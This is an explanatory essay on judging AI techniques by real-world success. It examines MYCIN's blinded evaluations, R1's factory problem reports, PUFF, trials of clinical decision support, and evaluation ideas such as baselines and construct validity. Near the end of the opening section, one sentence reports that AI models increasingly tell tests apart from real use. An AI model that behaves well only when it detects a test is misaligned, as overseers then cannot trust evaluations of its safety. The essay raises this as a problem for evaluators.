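# Judging AI techniques and safety methods by how they perform in practical use

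## What does it mean to judge an AI method by practical success?

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often settle arguments about a method by asking whether it works on real problems. Two programs from around 1980 show that this question can be hard to answer. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, scored higher than Stanford's own specialists in a blinded test, but no hospital ever used it in routine care. R1, which planned the assembly of computers at Digital Equipment Corporation, had problems reported on about 40% of its orders over eight months of 1980, but the company's factories came to depend on it.

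The MYCIN scores come from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), in which Yu, Fagan and colleagues asked eight outside experts to judge prescriptions for ten meningitis cases without knowing who had written them. The experts approved 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, against an average of 55.5% for five Stanford faculty members. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a later chapter by the MYCIN team, confirms that the program never entered routine patient care. The R1 figure comes from *The Formative Years* by R1's developer, McDermott, who adds that some of the reports were mistakes by the people filing them. A few years later Polit, who worked at Digital, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that the program had become "an integral part of the manufacturing process".

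Both programs reasoned with if-then rules, but the method succeeded in practice at Digital and not in the hospitals, so practical success is not a simple test of a method.

### Technique, system and deployment

MYCIN and R1 were expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, to a narrow task. One of R1's rules, much shortened, is that if the next part to install is a certain kind of terminal interface, and a board of the right type has enough free slots, then R1 should check whether the cabinet has panel space for it. A separate piece of software, the inference engine, finds the rules that fit the case and applies them.

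Rule-based inference is a technique, a general method that many programs can use. MYCIN was a system, one program with its medical rules, its data and the terminal intended for doctors. A deployment is the use of a system by its intended users, for its real purpose, outside the developers' direct control. MYCIN was never deployed, but its technique was used in other systems. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book, recounts how the team reused the program's general parts, without the medical rules, to build systems for other fields of medicine and engineering. One of these, PUFF, interpreted lung-function tests.

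The same distinction holds for current AI. A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such a model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface. If a shop's chatbot gives customers the wrong refund policy, the model may be at fault, or the shop may have supplied it with last year's policy.

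Safety methods are also techniques, meant to prevent, detect or limit harmful behaviour by an AI system. For example, training a small model to flag requests for help with weapons is a safety method. The filter a company trains this way, with its own data and blocking threshold, is part of a particular system, and switching it on for the public is a deployment.

Success at one of these levels does not establish success at another without further argument. A deployment may do well mostly because a skilled team repairs the program every week, and a sound technique may be part of a system that nobody can bear to use. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, surveyed more than 125 papers on testing AI and observed that evaluators typically judge an algorithm or component by its effect on the systems that use it, often several of them. One deployment is only a single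 case, and its result also depends on the data, the interface and the staff.

### Five meanings of practical success

The word "success" also has several meanings. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in which MYCIN's developers drew lessons from their own trials, describes nine stages in the life of an expert system, from setting its goals to general release. Separate stages cover the quality of the advice, acceptance by users, extended use in a prototype setting, and usefulness on a large scale. In the early 1980s, when the chapter was written, only a few expert systems had gone through a structured test of their advice, and essentially none had gone through a formal test of acceptance.

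These stages and the chapter's remarks on cost suggest five things people mean by practical success: correct output on real cases, acceptance by users, continued use, measured benefit against a baseline, and profit.

Even correct output, seemingly the simplest measure of success, requires someone to decide what counts as correct. Patient outcomes are an unreliable test of medical advice, because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others recover despite the wrong drug. MYCIN's developers therefore counted the program as correct when it agreed with the experts, and accepted that both might be wrong.

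Physical tasks raise a similar problem. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated runs of AI agents controlling smart-home devices with matched runs on the real equipment. All 240 trials with lights succeeded in an advanced simulator. A camera in the room recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second, all of which a check on the light's final state would have missed. Whether such brief failures matter depends on what the light is for.

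Acceptance means that the intended users are willing to work with the program. They may reject good advice because the program words its questions badly, responds slowly or requires typing. They may also accept bad advice because it is fluently written, so acceptance is weak evidence of correctness. If developers test the advice first and find that it is good, they can look for the cause of any later rejection in the interface or the working routine.

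Continued use is another sign of practical success. A hospital ward may try a program for a month out of curiosity, but if the staff still use it after two years, somebody presumably finds it worth the effort. However, they may also keep using it out of habit, or because of a long contract or an order from management.

Measured benefit requires a comparison. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define the utility of an AI system as a change in what a person is able to do:

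U = C_after − C_before

C stands for a set of measurements, such as the quality of the person's decisions or how much they remember later, taken for a particular person, goal and setting. "Before" can mean either what the person could do before they ever used the system or what they can do without help at the same point in time. Suppose a student's essays earn 60 points before a course, and at the end the student earns 80 with an AI assistant and 55 without. The assistant adds 25 points while the student is using it, but the student's unaided score, which is the one to compare when judging the assistant as a teaching tool, fell by five points over the course.

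Even then, the subtraction does not show that the assistant caused the loss. The course may have been poor, or the final essay harder. Testing this would require a comparison with similar students who took the same course without the assistant. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe utility as a counterfactual change, a difference from what would otherwise have happened, but a before-and-after measurement of one group cannot show what that would have been.

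Finally, profit measures only financial return. A vendor can profit from a program that does little for the buyer, and a program that saves lives can lose money if its upkeep costs more than hospitals will pay.

A method can be widely used and still perform poorly on real cases, as a hospital warning system shows. Epic, a supplier of medical-records software, developed a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hospitals deployed it widely. According to 2021 findings that Mondal and Bhardwaj cite, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients, although it had done well in internal validation. Neither its wide use nor its poor detection rate shows whether patients fared better with the model than without it. A model that catches a third of cases could still help if doctors would have overlooked those patients, and it could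 do harm if its alerts drew nurses away from others.

### Baselines, ablations, validity and shift

A baseline is the alternative to which we compare a method, such as current practice or a simpler tool. Someone who takes a herbal remedy and recovers from a cold within a week has learned little about the remedy, since most colds clear up in about that time anyway. Bengio and colleagues use "uplift study" to mean a trial that compares people who have access to an AI system with people who have, for example, only the internet.

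Many tests of AI lack such a comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models and found that about a third compared the results with human performance. Without a reference point, it is hard to tell whether a score of 70% is good.

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributed. MYCIN's developers ran a similar experiment on certainty factors, the numbers in the program's rules for how strongly a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. Two team members varied these numbers over a wide range instead of removing them, and *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that the program's decisions hardly changed. The team concluded that the content of the rules mattered more than the exact numbers.

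A successful deployment shows that a system's parts were sufficient together, but without an ablation it doesn't show whether each part was necessary. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes this about MYCIN's design. Ablations can mislead too. If two parts do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a careless reader could conclude that neither matters.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. Driving ability is one example. A multiple-choice test on road signs measures something related to it, but a person could get full marks and still be unable to park.

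Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into the quality of interest, a task that stands in for it, and a scoring rule. In GSM8K, the quality is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. The task can be a poor stand-in for the quality, and the rule can score the task badly. If two mathematics tests measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on geography trivia. If all three correlate equally, the mathematics tests may be measuring some general skill at benchmarks.

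Testing on real tasks removes some of these doubts but not all of them. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in that review used complete real tasks. One deployment that Mondal and Bhardwaj list involved a health-care program that used an insurer's costs as a stand-in for patients' medical need, which was the wrong measure even though the patients and the money were real. Measures of practical success therefore need the same scrutiny as benchmarks. Sales figures, for example, have high construct validity as a measure of demand but much less as a measure of the technique inside the product.

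Distribution shift is a change between the conditions in which people gather evidence and those in which they apply it. Ten years of safe driving in a flat, warm town is little evidence that someone can drive safely on icy mountain roads. Bean and colleagues give the example of a math exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A language model's score on that exam would not predict its performance on larger numbers.

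Time can have the same effect on an unchanged program. Work on MYCIN stopped in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had changed how doctors treated several common infections. The program would still have given its old answers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) lists users, environments, operating conditions and ways of failing among the things that change after a system enters service. A good record in practical use therefore needs a date and a description of the conditions, just as a laboratory score does.

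### The questions that follow

Schwartz and Waters (2026) write in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that leaders of organisations have to make high-stakes decisions about AI without dependable evidence of what the systems do in their own settings. A record of practical success seems to provide that evidence, but how much can we conclude from it? For example, did the commercial fortunes of expert systems reflect the merits of rules as a technique, or those of the companies that sold them? More generally, when should success on a real problem settle an argument about a technique, and which problems fairly test systems that attempt almost any task? What does a field trial add to a test on sample cases?

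Safety methods pose their own difficulty because success means that nothing bad happens. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. Should researchers judge safety methods by practical tasks at all, and how much trouble-free use would show that a method works?

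## How was MYCIN tested, and why did it never reach the wards?

Specialists judged MYCIN's recommendations in three studies in the 1970s. The program did well in the last one, which was blinded, but the trial its developers planned on hospital wards never took place.

### The program and its two purposes

A doctor treating a severe infection often has to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the organism, which usually takes a day or two. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, describes four decisions the doctor faces: whether the infection is serious enough to treat, which organisms could be causing it, which drugs are likely to work against them, and which of those drugs suits the patient, given their age, allergies and kidney function.

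MYCIN gave advice on all four, using about 450 if-then rules and about 1,000 further facts stored in tables. Its inference engine worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To find out whether C was true, it looked for a rule such as "if B, then C", then for a rule such as "if A, then B", and finally asked the doctor whether A was true. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. At the end, the program kept the organisms with enough evidence behind them and chose drugs to cover them all.

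The builders had good reason to think doctors needed help. The opening chapter cites a 1972 study of a community hospital in which 340 patients received antibiotics or similar drugs. A panel of doctors and pharmacists judged only 13% of the treatment decisions to be rational and 66% to be clearly irrational. The project's medical goal was to build a program that hospitals and private practices could and would use to prescribe better.

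MYCIN's scientific goal was to find out how close a program could get to expert-level problem solving in a field as complex as medicine using only rules. The project had to divide its people and money between this goal and its clinical one. The US National Institutes of Health funded MYCIN for three years, after which the project found funding only for its computer science work.

### Three rounds of expert judgement

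Shortliffe ran the first study, on bacteremia (bacteria in the blood), for his 1974 dissertation. Five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford each tried the program on one case and then read printouts of its questions and advice for 14 more. They approved of just under 75% of its advice. Some complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a printout, and they seemed to hold the program to a stricter standard than they would a human consultant.

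For the second study, also on bacteremia, the team recruited five specialists from Stanford and five from other centres as judges. The team gave them copies of the patients' charts instead of printouts and paid them a small fee, though some still took more than a year to return their forms. The program's rules had improved considerably since the first study, but approval was again about 75%.

This disappointed the developers, who had wanted a majority of experts to approve of MYCIN's advice in at least 90% of cases before any clinical use. MYCIN might have been giving poor advice in a quarter of cases, but the judges might also have distrusted computers, or disagreed so much that nobody could have scored 90%. One judge objected that the computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. The team could not tell these explanations apart because the judges had no human prescriptions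 to rate alongside the program's.

The third study, the blinded one on meningitis, supplied the missing comparison between MYCIN and human prescribers. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The team ran MYCIN on written summaries of these cases and gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty members, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

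The eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions, giving 800 judgements, without knowing that a computer program was among the prescribers. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to his or her own choice or a reasonable alternative. Yu and colleagues reported these results:

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases approved by at least five of eight judges (of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
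|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The student came last and the resident scored below most of the faculty, which suggests that the ratings measured something like medical skill. The ratings also changed how the developers saw their earlier results. If Stanford's own specialists won majority approval in fewer than half of these cases, 75% was probably a respectable score, and the 90% target had been unrealistic.

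This reading is plausible, but it applies a result from one disease to another. The meningitis cases were deliberately hard, and the faculty might have done better on the bacteremia cases, which no human prescriber attempted in the first two studies. The developers also later overstated the human scores in *The Problem of Evaluation*, which gives the best faculty ratings as 70 to 80%. The highest in the published results is 62.5%.

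Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the data in 1979 and found that two judges chosen at random would disagree about a prescription roughly four times in ten. With this much disagreement, even an excellent prescriber cannot score close to 100%, and everyone's scores move towards the middle. Letsinger also worked out how the other judges would have rated each judge's own treatment choices. The judges averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. However, they may have had an advantage, because they could look at the ten prescriptions before writing down their own.

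### What ten cases could not show

MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80, so a single judge changing two ratings would have erased it. Letsinger found that 37 of the 800 ratings contradicted another rating by the same judge, for example when a judge accepted a treatment from one prescriber and rejected the identical treatment from another. That is an average of nearly four per prescriber, which is more than MYCIN's two-rating lead.

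The 80 ratings were also less informative than 80 independent ratings would have been, because they came from eight people judging the same ten prescriptions. A statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good (p < 0.01), but the low scores of the student and the resident could account for much of that. The data support the claim that MYCIN did about as well as specialists on hard cases presented in writing, but do not establish that it was better than the best of them.

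For a hospital thinking of installing MYCIN, the comparison with existing care matters more than the comparison with Stanford's faculty. MYCIN and the doctors who had treated the patients each won majority approval in seven of the ten cases, and neither ever failed to cover a treatable organism. The main difference was in how many drugs they prescribed. The doctors prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

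MYCIN's potential benefit in these cases was therefore mostly its restraint in prescribing, which reduces side effects. But that restraint also lost it some judges' approval. In all three cases where it failed to win a majority, it had recommended penicillin alone, and at least half of the judges wanted a combination of drugs. The panel was reading case summaries, so its ratings could not show whether a doctor with a gravely ill patient would have followed the narrower advice.

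Every patient in the study also had infectious meningitis, so the study provides little evidence of how MYCIN would have handled patients who only seemed to have it. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases was a small number, which they attributed to the judges' limited time. They reported that informal testing on several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence.

### Nine steps from design to release

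The developers did not think that a test of advice, however large, could settle whether a program was ready for use. *The Problem of Evaluation* sets out nine steps:

1. Design the system and state its long-range goals, including how to measure success.
2. Build a first prototype to show that the idea is feasible.
3. Refine the program by running informal test cases and collecting comments from experts and users.
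4. Formally evaluate the quality of its advice.
5. Formally evaluate whether its intended users find it acceptable.
6. Run it for an extended period in one real setting, or "field testing".
7. Study its usefulness on a large scale, among users who had no part in its development.
8. Change the program so that it can be widely distributed.
9. Release it, with firm plans for maintenance and updates.

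MYCIN completed the fourth step and stopped there.

Evaluators who test the quality of a program's advice before testing whether users accept it can more easily trace why users reject the program. They also avoid wasting effort on perfecting the interface of a program that recommends the wrong drugs.

The seventh step is to measure things such as cost and how people carry out the task, before and after a large group of new users receives the program. A system could give good advice that its users like and still fail this step, for instance if it takes up more of their time than the improvement is worth.

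The separation is not quite as clean as the developers suggested, because the quality of advice can depend on who uses the program. In the meningitis study, MYCIN worked from careful summaries. On a ward, busy doctors would have typed in the facts themselves, and the program had few defences against mistakes. The computer scientist John McCarthy once told it that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and it accepted this. If a ward trial had gone badly, poor advice based on poor data could still have been a cause.

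### Why the ward trial never took place

By the late 1970s MYCIN was fully operational, and a clinical trial would have taken relatively little extra work. The developers decided against one because they expected doctors to reject the program. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives their reasons, few of which had to do with the quality of the advice.

Most doctors were satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics, so they had little motive to consult a computer. To use MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to dozens of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held, but the team lacked the resources to link the machines. MYCIN ran on a shared research computer, and when many people were using it, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour, which was longer than a doctor needed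 to phone a specialist.

MYCIN also needed rules for more kinds of infection, but the two infectious-disease experts who might have supplied them, Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, were leaving Stanford, and the team struggled to find money for the work. The researchers had become more interested in the weaknesses they had found in MYCIN's design, and preferred to address them in a new program. From late 1978 they kept MYCIN only for demonstrations and student projects.

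The developers' prediction that doctors would reject MYCIN is convincing, but they had several reasons to move on and never tested it on a ward. Doctors might have found a half-hour consultation intolerable for routine infections but worthwhile for a puzzling case of meningitis at a hospital with no specialist. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team admitted that it had ended up designing a program largely for doctors outside universities, with whom it had no daily contact.

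The MYCIN team's next program, ONCOCIN, gives some idea of what they might have learned from a trial of MYCIN. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients enrolled in research studies, and a Stanford clinic began using it on a limited basis in May 1981. This time the researchers studied the clinic's routine first. Doctors spent five to seven minutes at the terminal instead of filling in a required paper form.

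Even so, the doctors found problems that the designers had not foreseen. They disliked the program's interruptions for extra questions and objected to justifying trivial dose changes, such as those caused by a different pill size. The team fixed both problems. It later added a printer that produced notes on each visit, which made the system more attractive because doctors no longer had to dictate them. The clinic also had a data manager on hand whenever the program was running, so the program's acceptance there was partly due to human help.

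### What MYCIN's performance showed about rules

The scientific half of the project did not depend on a ward trial. To build MYCIN, the developers had to choose a model of diagnosis and methods for representing knowledge, controlling the reasoning, handling uncertainty and collecting rules from experts. Their working hypothesis was that these choices together were sufficient for a program that performed well. If MYCIN had failed, at least one of the choices would have been suspect. It succeeded, so the hypothesis held, but the developers pointed out that "sufficiency is a weak claim", since better choices might exist.

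Even the claim that rules were sufficient needs some care, because MYCIN did not use rules alone. The outside specialists in the third study graded its choice of drugs. The part of the program that put together a drug plan relied on specialised procedures, because the many comparisons between possible plans were hard to express as rules. The blinded study therefore tested a mixture of techniques. The problem was also favourable, and the developers credited part of their success to choosing a task with a limited vocabulary and several acceptable answers to each case.

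MYCIN's success at giving advice also didn't carry over to teaching. The team built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN's rules, assuming that rules that could solve problems could also train students. But a rule might link a symptom directly to a conclusion and leave out the medical mechanism that connects them, which students need to understand and remember the rule.

The best evidence that MYCIN's general approach could work in a hospital came from PUFF, the lung-test program built on its framework. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983), in *PUFF*, describe how Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco used the program routinely from 1979. It interpreted tests for about ten patients a day and had handled more than 4,000 cases by the time they wrote. A specialist checked each report and accepted about 85% without changes. Most of the others only needed a remark comparing the results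 with those of an earlier visit, which PUFF had not been designed to make.

Hurried checking could partly explain an acceptance rate like this, but the team had also tested the program separately. After tuning it on 107 cases, they froze it and ran it on 144 new ones. They counted two diagnoses as in close agreement if they differed by no more than one degree of severity, such as mild and moderate. By that measure, the program agreed with the specialist who had helped to build it in 96% of cases, and with an outside doctor in 89%. The two doctors agreed with each other in 92%.

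PUFF avoided most of the problems that had kept MYCIN off the wards. The laboratory's computer already held the test results, so nobody had to answer the program's questions. PUFF also saved the specialists time by producing reports they had previously dictated. Its success is therefore hard to credit to rules alone. To run the program on the hospital's own computer, the team translated its rules into procedures in BASIC, an ordinary programming language. Rules had helped the specialists spell out what they knew, which they had found difficult before, but the hospital no longer needed MYCIN's inference engine to use that knowledge.

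### Later trials of decision support

Neither the MYCIN studies nor PUFF's record showed whether patients did better. Controlled trials of later programs, which compared care with and without a computer's advice, came closer to answering this. Hunt, Haynes and colleagues reviewed 68 such trials in *Effects of Computer-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Physician Performance and Patient Outcomes* (1998). Doctors' performance improved in 9 of 15 trials of advice on drug doses and in 14 of 19 trials of systems for preventive care, but in only 1 of 5 trials of diagnostic aids.

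*Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance and Patient Outcomes* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) updated this review to cover 100 trials, 88% of them randomised. It counted a trial as a success if at least half of the outcomes measured improved significantly. By this standard, 19 of 29 systems for dosing or prescribing improved doctors' performance, compared with 4 of 10 diagnostic systems. This suggests that diagnostic systems may be less effective, but the gap would have closed if three more of the ten had succeeded.

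Diagnosis may be the harder area to improve because, as Wyatt (1999) argued in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, doctors seldom need help with it. Many patients already have a diagnosis, or a specific test will supply one. When doctors in one study could search the medical literature while treating patients, 41% of their queries concerned the choice of therapy and only 6% concerned diagnosis. Wyatt thought it curious that MYCIN's builders had chosen to work on diagnosis. But their program also recommended treatment, which is what the outside specialists graded.

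Two of Wyatt's examples suggest that the choice of problem matters more than the label. A program to help emergency staff manage patients with chest pain hardly improved matters, because delays came largely from a shortage of beds in the cardiac unit. A diagnostic program from Leeds for acute abdominal pain used simple probability calculations instead of rules, and Wyatt credited it with halving serious errors and unnecessary operations in 12 hospitals.

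Two other findings by Garg and colleagues are relevant to MYCIN. Systems that prompted doctors automatically succeeded in 73% of trials, against 47% for those that doctors had to activate themselves, as they would have had to with MYCIN. Systems also succeeded in 74% of trials run by their own developers and 28% of trials run by others. Developers may be better at installing their software and training its users, or they may design and report trials in ways that favour it. Either way, a hospital that buys such a system should not count on getting the developers' results.

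Evidence of benefit to patients was much weaker. Of the 52 trials in the 2005 review that measured patient outcomes, only 7 found an improvement. Many trials were too small to show whether the system helped, so the other systems were not necessarily useless. Of the eight trials in the 1998 review that found no benefit to patients, only three had more than an 80% chance of detecting a clinically important effect.

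MYCIN never had a trial on hospital wards, but a more recent decision support system did. *Leveraging electronic medical records to evaluate a computerized decision support system for staphylococcus bacteremia* (2025) covered 5,056 patients with staphylococcal bacteria in their blood, on 134 wards of five university hospitals. Deaths in hospital were not meaningfully more common with the software than under standard care. For patients with the more dangerous species, *Staphylococcus aureus*, the trial could not establish the same for death or relapse within 90 days. The doctors rated the software easy to use but reported using it little.

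## What did factory use of R1 reveal that its acceptance test had not?

Factory use revealed that R1 did one of its main jobs in a way the factories could not use. R1 had passed its acceptance test in late 1979, and people at Digital Equipment Corporation expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon afterwards. But from May to December 1980, about 40% of its orders had problem reports. Even so, the 12 mistakes R1 made in the test turned out to predict its error rate in the factories quite well.

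### From an order to a computer

Digital let customers choose the parts of their computers from a long list, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. An order for a VAX-11/780, the first model R1 handled, typically had about 90 parts, including cabinets, disk drives, circuit boards and cables. Before assembly, technical editors in the plants had to check that the order was complete, work out where every part went, and draw diagrams for the technicians.

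R1, which Digital later called XCON, added any missing parts to the order and then produced the diagrams. It used a database of the 420 parts that Digital supported for the VAX, with about eight properties for each. By April 1980, R1 had 772 rules. In *R1*, a technical report, McDermott (1980) translates several of them into English. Under one rule, roughly, if R1 is assigning power supplies, and a cabinet contains a module and has space for that module's power supply, but no power supply on the order is free, R1 finds one of the right voltage and frequency and adds it to the order.

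A second rule applies when a power supply is free, and puts it in the space. A third applies to one type of module that also needs a special regulator. When more than one rule fits, the inference engine uses the most specific, so it chooses the third rule over the second. The engine then checks again which rules fit. An average order took more than 1,000 of these steps.

R1 rarely had to undo a step, because its rules nearly always contained enough information to choose an acceptable one. The exception was fitting circuit boards into a limited number of slots, where it had to try several arrangements in two of 20 sample orders.

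The rules also made R1 easy to correct. When an expert objected to part of the output, McDermott could find the rule responsible, ask what the expert would have done instead, and add a more specific rule. He needed many sessions because the experts were bad at listing exceptions in advance. They would assure him he had heard everything relevant, then look at a diagram and ask how R1 could have done that. Between April and September 1979, the program grew from about 250 rules to about 750.

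### Fifty orders in late 1979

McDermott had promised Digital that by the end of September R1 would configure at least 75% of orders correctly and be easy to fix when it failed. In October and November, Digital tested whether the program was good enough to use in place of human experts. Six experts examined its output for the 50 most recent orders, spending eight hours on the first, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. After every ten orders, McDermott and a Digital engineer fixed the faults and ran the failed orders again with the next batch.

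In the acceptance test, R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of them concerned finer details than human editors worked out. If each mistake fell on a different order, R1 got 38 of the 50 orders (76%) completely right, just above the promised 75%, and 48 (96%) right at the editors' level of detail.

Digital's experts were very impressed and thought R1 would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses. But unlike the judges in MYCIN's blinded study, the experts knew they were checking a program and had no configurations by human editors to compare with R1's.

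Early use seemed to support the higher score. R1 went into regular use in January 1980, supervised by the technical editor who had configured the VAX orders before it. By April, experts had examined its output for more than 300 further orders and found only nine configurations unacceptable, or about 3%. McDermott (1980), *R1*, a short conference paper describing the program as of June, calls its configurations "consistently adequate".

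### Eight months of problem reports

Digital then introduced a form on which plant staff could report any machine they believed R1 had configured incorrectly. An engineer investigated each report. McDermott writes that the problems fell fairly evenly into five classes, so each class accounts for about a fifth of the 40%, or 8% of all orders:

| Cause of the report | Approximate share of all orders |
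|---|---|
| Incorrect rules | 8% |
| Missing rules | 8% |
| Incorrect description of a part in the database | 8% |
| Error in the data that staff gave to R1 | 8% |
| No real problem: the person reporting it was mistaken | 8% |

Faulty or missing rules affected about 16% of orders, and faulty part descriptions affected another 8%. Problems in another 16% were not R1's fault. The program's own error rate, counting both rules and data, was therefore about 24%, the same as 12 mistakes in 50 orders.

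Such an exact match is partly luck. If the 50 orders were a random sample, 12 failures are consistent with a true failure rate of about 14% to 37% (a 95% confidence interval). The comparison also assumes that each mistake in the test was on a separate order, that each report concerned a single fault, and that busy plant staff noticed as much as six experts who had an hour for each order. It is also unclear whether the 12 mistakes included database errors. McDermott wrote in his later history of the project that the experts reported errors in both the rules and the database, but in his April 1980 report he attributed the 12 mistakes to rules. If all 12 were rule errors, the test's 24% should be compared with 16% in the factories.

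On either reading, the test was a better guide to factory performance than the expected success rate of 90%. Even the low end of the range, a 14% failure rate, is worse than the 10% expected. The expectation would have been reasonable if correcting the 12 mistakes had removed most of R1's faults, but McDermott concluded in retrospect that the program had been run on only a tiny fraction of possible orders.

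His own figures suggest how much a small sample could miss. In the 20 sample orders, R1 used about a third of its rules every time and another third not at all, so many of the situations it had to handle were rare. If R1 had lacked rules for 20 situations, each arising independently in one order in 100, a test of 50 orders would typically have revealed about eight of them. After the developers fixed those, the other 12 would still have caused errors in about 11% of later orders.

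The 3% failure rate from early 1980 is harder to reconcile with the later reports. At about the same time, McDermott's group rewrote R1 in a newer version of its programming language, all of Digital's assembly plants in the United States began using it, and the average order became considerably more complex. The experts who checked the 300 orders may also have judged them at the level of detail that people worked at. In that case, the 3% should be compared with the test's two coarser mistakes in 50 orders, and the jump to 24% does not show that R1 had become worse.

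Testing R1's output alone could not reveal the mistakes that staff made when entering data and reporting problems. Digital had a "process development" team sort out these mistakes. The team's broader job was to improve the flow of information between the program and the parts of the company that used it.

### What the plants wanted

In July 1980 a plant manager complained that R1 was less helpful than it could be because it added missing parts to incomplete orders. This shocked McDermott, since adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building the program.

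When a plant received an incomplete order, it assembled as much of the machine as it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. R1's diagram of the completed machine was useless for this, because it included parts that the plant did not have and that the customer might not want. R1's output did at least show which orders were incomplete.

About 20% of the orders that plants received were incomplete, so the 50 test orders probably included around ten incomplete ones. The experts could watch R1 add parts to these orders and see nothing wrong, because they were checking whether the configurations were correct. A test of 500 orders with the same experts and instructions would probably have missed the problem too, because finding it took someone who had to build machines from the diagrams.

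McDermott and two Digital employees changed R1 so that it configured each incomplete order twice. The first pass identified the parts that could not work because the order lacked something they needed, and the second left those parts out. The change required about 50 rules and less than one person-month of work.

The plant then asked for R1 to handle special orders. Customers who bought many nearly identical machines sometimes wanted them arranged to suit a particular use, and a group at Digital wrote guidelines for these orders. R1 could not follow the guidelines, so McDermott's team added about 100 rules that adjusted its normal decisions.

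Digital's plan to use R1 in sales offices created further work. R1 had always laid out cabinets in a straight line, as if customers' rooms had unlimited length, so it could not work out the exact length of some cables. The developers had put off this problem because the plants had no information about customers' rooms. Because sales offices had that information, a proper floor layout became worthwhile, and adding it took about 100 more rules.

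Practical use changed R1's task. The program grew from about 500 rules in June 1980 to about 850 in December, but only about 100 of the new rules supplied missing knowledge that the problem reports had exposed. The other 250 gave it abilities that its acceptance test had not required.

Some of the changes also made R1 slower. At the end of the test it needed about 2.5 minutes of processor time per order. Larger orders, the second pass and a move to a different computer raised this to about 15 minutes by August 1980. Digital wanted less than two minutes. Charles Forgy, who had designed R1's programming language, was already working on a faster version.

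### Keeping the rules up to date

McDermott estimated that it took a little less than one person-year to get R1 ready for factory use. Digital's group for maintaining and extending it was to have 12 people in its first year, including five programmers who each needed about three months to become proficient in R1's language. According to Polit, the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, McDermott's university, before it could take over the program. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

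*The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history by KubeDojo, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) both show how far the program grew. The KubeDojo history draws on a 1984 account by McDermott and Judith Bachant of Digital.

| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 (demonstration) | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 (before the test) | 750 | McDermott |
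| June 1980 (after the rewrite) | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The number of rules is only a rough guide to what R1 could do. The 1980 rewrite removed about a third of them, mostly because they were unnecessary, and the new version could do more. The number of rules later grew mostly because Digital kept selling new machines and parts. According to KubeDojo, R1 had 5,500 part descriptions in November 1983, about 13 times as many as in 1980.

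Soloway and colleagues report that about half of R1's 6,200 rules changed every year, which is roughly 60 a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it had become increasingly difficult to change, and Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor.

This complicates the common claim that rules let a program grow piece by piece. In 1981 McDermott could fairly say that R1 supported the claim, because he had added the second pass and the special guidelines with almost no change to existing rules. By 1987 R1 had about seven times as many rules, and Digital's experience was different. Eight months of factory use exposed missing rules and an unsuitable feature, but it took years of maintenance to show how well the method coped with growth.

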